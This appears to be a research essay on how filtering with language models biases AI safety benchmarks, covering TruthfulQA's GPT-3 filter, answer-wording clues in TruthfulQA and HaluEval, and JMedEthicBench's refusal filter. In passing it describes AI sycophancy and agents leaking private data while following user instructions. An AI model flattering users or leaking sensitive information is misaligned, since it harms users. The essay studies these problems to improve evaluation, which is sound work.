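*MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that answers medical questions reveals sensitive facts about the patient. Language models added invented facts to published case reports, wrote questions that are easier to answer well with those facts, and wrote a reference answer to each. Two models from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, then checked each item for accuracy and completeness. An item stayed only if both models passed it, and the final test has 2,938 items. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a test of AI agents, uses a single judge model but requires each scenario to pass on five criteria, such as realism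 and the absence of explicit harmful instructions.

The share of items that survive such a filter varies widely with the subject. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) gives the counts for a set of short texts to classify, which is not a safety test but was built in a similar way. The model Qwen3.8-27B wrote texts to match given labels, then labelled them in a separate call without seeing the intended labels. The researchers discarded every text whose two labels differed, which left 2,833 of 3,391 texts, or 84%. The share was 97% for texts that mix Hindi and English and 48% for texts about how urgent a request is.

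Urgency is a matter of degree, so neighbouring levels are easy to confuse, which probably explains much of the loss. Sycophancy is also a matter of degree, so a filter that requires agreement may remove many borderline cases, where the reply is only slightly sycophantic.

### The same pool, filtered the other way

The pool of 1,000 items used earlier shows how confidence filtering differs from adversarial filtering. A model fails an item if it assigns a label other than the intended one. Models F and G each fail 200 items, including 120 that both fail. As before, 30 of the intended labels are wrong, and F gives the true label for all 30.

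| | Whole pool | F's failures kept | F's intended labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| F's score | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| G's score | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Wrong keys | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Perfect solver's score | 97% | 85% | 100% |

Confidence filtering favours the filter model, whereas adversarial filtering puts it at a disadvantage. The two models' scores differ by 80 items on both tests, which is 40% of the smaller test but only 10% of the larger one. If the builder uses G instead of F for confidence filtering, G scores 100% and F scores 90%.

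The filter also removes all 30 items with wrong keys, because F's true label never matches those keys. This is an advantage over adversarial filtering, which increases the share of such items. But the filter also removes 170 good items that F found difficult.

The filter removes all the wrong keys only if F doesn't make the same mistakes as the generator. If F agreed with 10 of the 30 wrong keys, those 10 would stay, and F would still score 100%, above a perfect solver's 98.75%. Shared mistakes are most likely when one model both writes and filters the items. Khan and L acknowledge this about their own data and add that the filter removes difficult but valid texts.

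Filtering can remove difficult items without making a set much easier. *PADMÉ* (2026) describes a collection of paired examples for testing the models that evaluate AI agents, which two judge models filtered in turn. Human annotators rated their certainty about each pair from 0 to 2. The average rose by only 0.02 over the two filtering stages, so the filtered pairs were barely easier for people. The ratings do not show whether the pairs became easier for models.

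### Recognising a behaviour and showing it

The arithmetic above concerns labelling, but a safety test measures how a model replies to users. F's 100% means that F recognises the sycophantic reply in every item, but F may still give that reply when a user asks a question. The filter's bias carries over to the safety score only to the extent that recognising sycophantic replies correlates with avoiding them.

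Suppose F gives the sycophantic reply in 30% of the pool's 1,000 items. If the rate is the same in the items F labels as intended and in the others, filtering leaves it at 30%. But if the rate is 20% in the 800 items F labels as intended and 70% in the other 200, the rate on the filtered test is 20%. F then looks safer than it is because the filter removed the situations in which it behaves worst.

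A model may recognise what it should do and still not do it. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier test of AI agents in which models answered questions about privacy correctly but leaked sensitive information while carrying out a user's instructions. A filter based on such a model's answers to the privacy questions would not necessarily make its behaviour look better.

In other cases, confidence does seem to be linked to the behavior being measured. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) built a set of questions for studying sycophancy and tried keeping only those the model answered with a probability above 0.5. Llama-70B was less sycophantic on questions it had answered more confidently, whether or not its original answer was correct. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to lower its measured rate of sycophancy. This is indirect evidence about safety tests filtered by label,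 because the model's confidence was in its answer to a factual question.

That bias can be worth accepting. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) kept only questions for which the model strongly and consistently favoured the correct answer. This makes each item better evidence of sycophancy, because a model that agrees with a user's mistake on such a question is probably being sycophantic, while on other questions it may agree because it lacks the correct answer. But the resulting rate applies only to questions the model answers reliably, and users are more likely to need a correction on questions it answers less reliably.

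### TruthfulQA and the filter based on GPT-3

*TruthfulQA* is a safety test that instead keeps questions that a model gets wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, because the model learned it from human writing. They expected larger models to give more of these answers, since larger models are better at imitating the text they learned from.

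TruthfulQA tested its questions on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, and discarded those the model consistently answered correctly over several attempts. This left 437 filtered questions. The paper then added 380 new questions, written without testing them on GPT-3.

The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which became the paper's best-known result. But one of those models had also been used to filter the questions, so the selection could explain part of the result.

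Lin and colleagues published scores for all questions and for the unfiltered ones, so the scores on the filtered questions can be calculated by subtraction. The table gives the average truth score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Parameters | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.8 | 28.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.6 | 30.3 | 1.3 |
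| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 25.8 | 21.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 (filter) | 175 billion | 28.4 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 38.4 | 38.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28.7 | 23.8 | 4.9 |

The filter model scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions, while the other five models lost about 4 points on average. This looks like the extra drop for the filter's own model seen in the filter-swapping experiments. The largest of the four GPT-3 models was the least truthful on the filtered questions, by 7 points. On the unfiltered questions, it scored 2.6 points above the version with 6.7 billion parameters, but with only 380 questions that difference could easily be due to chance.

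So the claim that the largest GPT-3 was the least truthful depends on the filtered questions, but the broader claim that larger models tend to be less truthful does not. On the unfiltered questions, the smallest GPT-3 still beat the largest by 9.4 points, and GPT-Neo beat the much larger GPT-J by 9.7. Neither GPT-Neo nor GPT-J had been used to filter the questions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher, made a similar argument. It said selection would be expected to lower the largest GPT-3's score, but noted that other model families showed the same trend.

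The people who wrote the unfiltered questions had already learned what kinds of question GPT-3 got wrong, so these questions are not a completely neutral comparison. To check whether odd phrasing alone explained the wrong answers, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. Both results suggest that the misconceptions caused most of the false answers.

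The scoring rule is a bigger reason than the filter to qualify the claim that larger models are less truthful. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "no comment" is a truthful answer. Only 73% of the smallest GPT-3's answers contained relevant information, compared with 98% of the largest one's. Larger models gave more false answers, but the share of answers that were both true and informative was 14.2% for the smallest GPT-3 and 18.2% for the largest.

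The trend also weakened with newer models. Lin and colleagues report that truthfulness rose with size again in the largest versions of Gopher, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences) and a model from Anthropic. Anthropic's model improved only after it was trained to follow a prompt asking for honesty, and without that training it showed the old pattern. The finding therefore applied mainly to models trained only to imitate text.

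The filter still affects how researchers can use TruthfulQA. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) created new questions of the same kind to test whether models had seen the published ones in training. It covered only the unfiltered questions, because writing new filtered ones would have required the original GPT-3, which is no longer available. It also found that two later GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions than on the filtered ones.

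### Clues in the answers of truthfulness tests

Filtering on GPT-3's failures did not remove clues from the wording of TruthfulQA's answers. During the filtering, GPT-3 wrote its own replies without seeing any answer options, so the filter could not detect clues in those options. In a version of the test that Lin and other researchers released in 2025, the model chooses between one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues checked all 790 answer pairs with a partial-input test that hides the question.

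They described each answer with six features of its wording:

- the number of negative words, such as "no" and "not"
- whether it opens with a negation
- how often it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

A simple classifier using only these features classified answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation was by far the strongest clue. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

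Some of this is unavoidable. Many people wrongly believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so when a question asks what happens if you do it, the right answer is that nothing in particular happens. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negation is often appropriate in such answers. But a model that always prefers the more negative answer would score well without knowing the facts.

To compare ways of removing the clues, they used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 means the features don't help, and 1 means they always separate true from false. The full set of pairs has an AUC of 0.715.

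Their own method repeatedly deletes the pair that contributes most to the pattern the classifier uses, then retrains the classifier. Once the AUC falls to a chosen limit, the method puts back any deleted pair that does not push the AUC above that limit again. They compared this method with AFLite.

| Method, with 476 pairs left | AUC of the six features |
|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0.715 |
| AFLite | 0.603 |
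| Targeted pruning | 0.528 |

AFLite removed roughly half of the leakage, and targeted pruning removed most of it. The comparison is biased towards targeted pruning, which chose its deletions using the same six features that were used to measure leakage. AFLite may have removed other clues that these features don't capture. Still, a builder who knows which clues to remove seems better off targeting them directly than relying on a general filter.

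Another experiment gives some independent support. Namjoo and colleagues made 131 new pairs in which the false answers have the style of TruthfulQA's true ones, and the true answers are plain positive statements. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using the representations of a different model. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the new pairs was 26.7% after training on all of TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the pruned version. Pruning improved five of the nine classifiers by more than chance would explain. On another 131 pairs, written in a natural style, it made no clear difference to any of the nine.

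Pruning also changed what the test covers. Only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics survived, while all 9 about subjective matters did. Slightly fewer pairs survived among the filtered questions (56%) than among the unfiltered ones (65%). This fits the point that filtering on GPT-3's own replies did not remove clues in the answer options.

The clues can be much stronger when a model writes the wrong answers. HaluEval QA tests whether a model can tell accurate answers from hallucinated ones, which are plausible falsehoods written by a language model. The six features separate the two with an AUC of 0.973, the highest of the 14 benchmarks that Namjoo and colleagues audited. Hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, so counting words is nearly enough to tell them apart.

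Another test, HaluBench, took two-thirds of its examples from HaluEval QA, and length predicts the labels in that part with an AUC of 0.971. A filter that checks only whether each label is correct would not have prevented this, because correct labels can still be predictable from length.

### A medical test filtered by refusals

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models resist unethical medical requests in Japanese. It filtered questions by models' behaviour rather than their labels. Five models each wrote ten harmful questions for each of 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association, 3,350 in total. Five other models then responded to the questions, and the benchmark kept those that at least two models refused to answer. A program detected refusals from stock phrases such as "I cannot answer". This left 1,935 questions, or 58%.

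The filter models here did the same task as the models being tested, so the gap between recognising a behaviour and showing it largely disappears. But the rule removes every question that at least four of the five models answered. Some of those questions were probably harmless and worth dropping, but others may have been harmful questions that nearly every model wrongly answered, which are the most useful ones in a safety test. Removing them may leave a set on which models look safer than they are. The effect on the benchmark's published scores is less direct, because the final version spreads its requests over several turns of conversation.

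Liu and colleagues also checked whether the filter favoured models from the same families as the five filter models. They compared 15 models from those families with three from other developers (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). Two judge models scored every response from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest.

| Family | Models tested | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
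| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside the filter's families | 3 | 6.17 |

Among the 15 models, those from the same families as the filter models averaged 7.3, about 1.1 points more than models from other families. A test that treated each model as one observation found no significant difference (*p* = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models probably score well because they are safer, since the Gemini and DeepSeek models also came from the filter models' families but scored below those from other families. They also note that Claude Sonnet 4, a filter model, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1, which was not used in the filter.

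That conclusion is plausible, but the check is weak. With only three outside models, the test could easily miss a bias of a whole point. Another of their estimates puts the difference at 0.03 to 2.11 points, a range that only just excludes zero. Opus 4.1 may be safer than Sonnet 4, so the order of those two models is little evidence either way.

The bias also need not help all five families equally, because under the two-refusals rule the models that refuse most often have the most influence on which questions stay. If the Claude and GPT filter models refused more often than the others, the filter would have selected mainly for questions that those two refuse, and the scores would look much as they do in the table. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a remaining effect, and they recommend validation by people or fully independent models.

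### Checks for filtered safety tests

A second filter model from another developer can reveal labels that depend on which model assigned them. Khan and L had Google's Gemma label the texts in their test sets, and its labels matched Qwen's for 94–99% of the texts. They ran this check only on texts that Qwen had already kept, so it could not reveal good texts that Qwen had removed.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for AI agents. The judge model GLM-5.2 kept 2,871 of 4,413 examples, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol made the same decision on 91 of 100 examples chosen at random before filtering. Such a sample is more informative than one drawn only from the examples that were kept. Two judges that each kept 65% of the examples at random would agree only about 55% of the time. However, comparing the two models' decisions cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

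Requiring two models to approve every item does not necessarily improve a test set. In *PADMÉ*, human annotators agreed with the intended label in 14 of 36 examples that the first judge had rejected, so most of what it removed was bad. They agreed in 8 of 10 examples that only the second judge had rejected, close to the 85% agreement on examples that both had accepted. Ten examples are too few for a firm conclusion, but the second judge may have been discarding good examples.

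Testing held-out models can show whether the filter gives its own model family an advantage, if some of them are about as safe as the filter models on other tests. Otherwise, a better score could come from either the filter or a real difference in safety, as with the Claude and GPT models in JMedEthicBench.

The builder can avoid that difficulty by setting aside a random sample of items before filtering and scoring every model on both the sample and the finished test. In the example with F and G, both models score 80% on the sample, but on the finished test F scores 100% and G scores 90%. The filter has raised both scores and given F a 10-point advantage, which the builder can see without knowing which model is better. The sample must be large enough, because with 200 items chance alone could shift the gap between the two models by five or six points. Liu and colleagues could still run a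 version of this check by including some of the 1,415 questions that their filter removed.

People should check the labels in the sample, because it still contains the errors that the filter would have removed. Their ratings can also show whether the filter's decisions match human judgment. For *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how readily models accept misinformation, two annotators rated 120 generated texts that a judge model had accepted and 60 it had rejected. The accepted texts averaged 3.24 and the rejected ones 2.95. A randomly chosen accepted text would get a better rating than a rejected one only about 59% of the time, which the study treats as a limitation of the judge. Clinical experts reviewed a fifth of the items for MedPriv-Bench, all of which had passed the filter, so they could not find good items it had removed. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people reviewed every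 machine-written scenario, which is more reliable but costs much more.

A partial-input test finds clues in the wording that the other three checks can easily miss. For a test with fixed replies, the builder hides the user's message and trains a simple classifier on the replies alone. A high score does not always mean that the items are bad, because a gushing reply can be recognisably sycophantic even without the user's message. Differences in length and tone are a greater worry, because if the sycophantic reply is usually longer, a model that prefers long replies will look sycophantic even if it never flatters anyone. Counting the words in both sets of replies takes a few minutes and would have exposed the length difference in HaluEval QA before its release.
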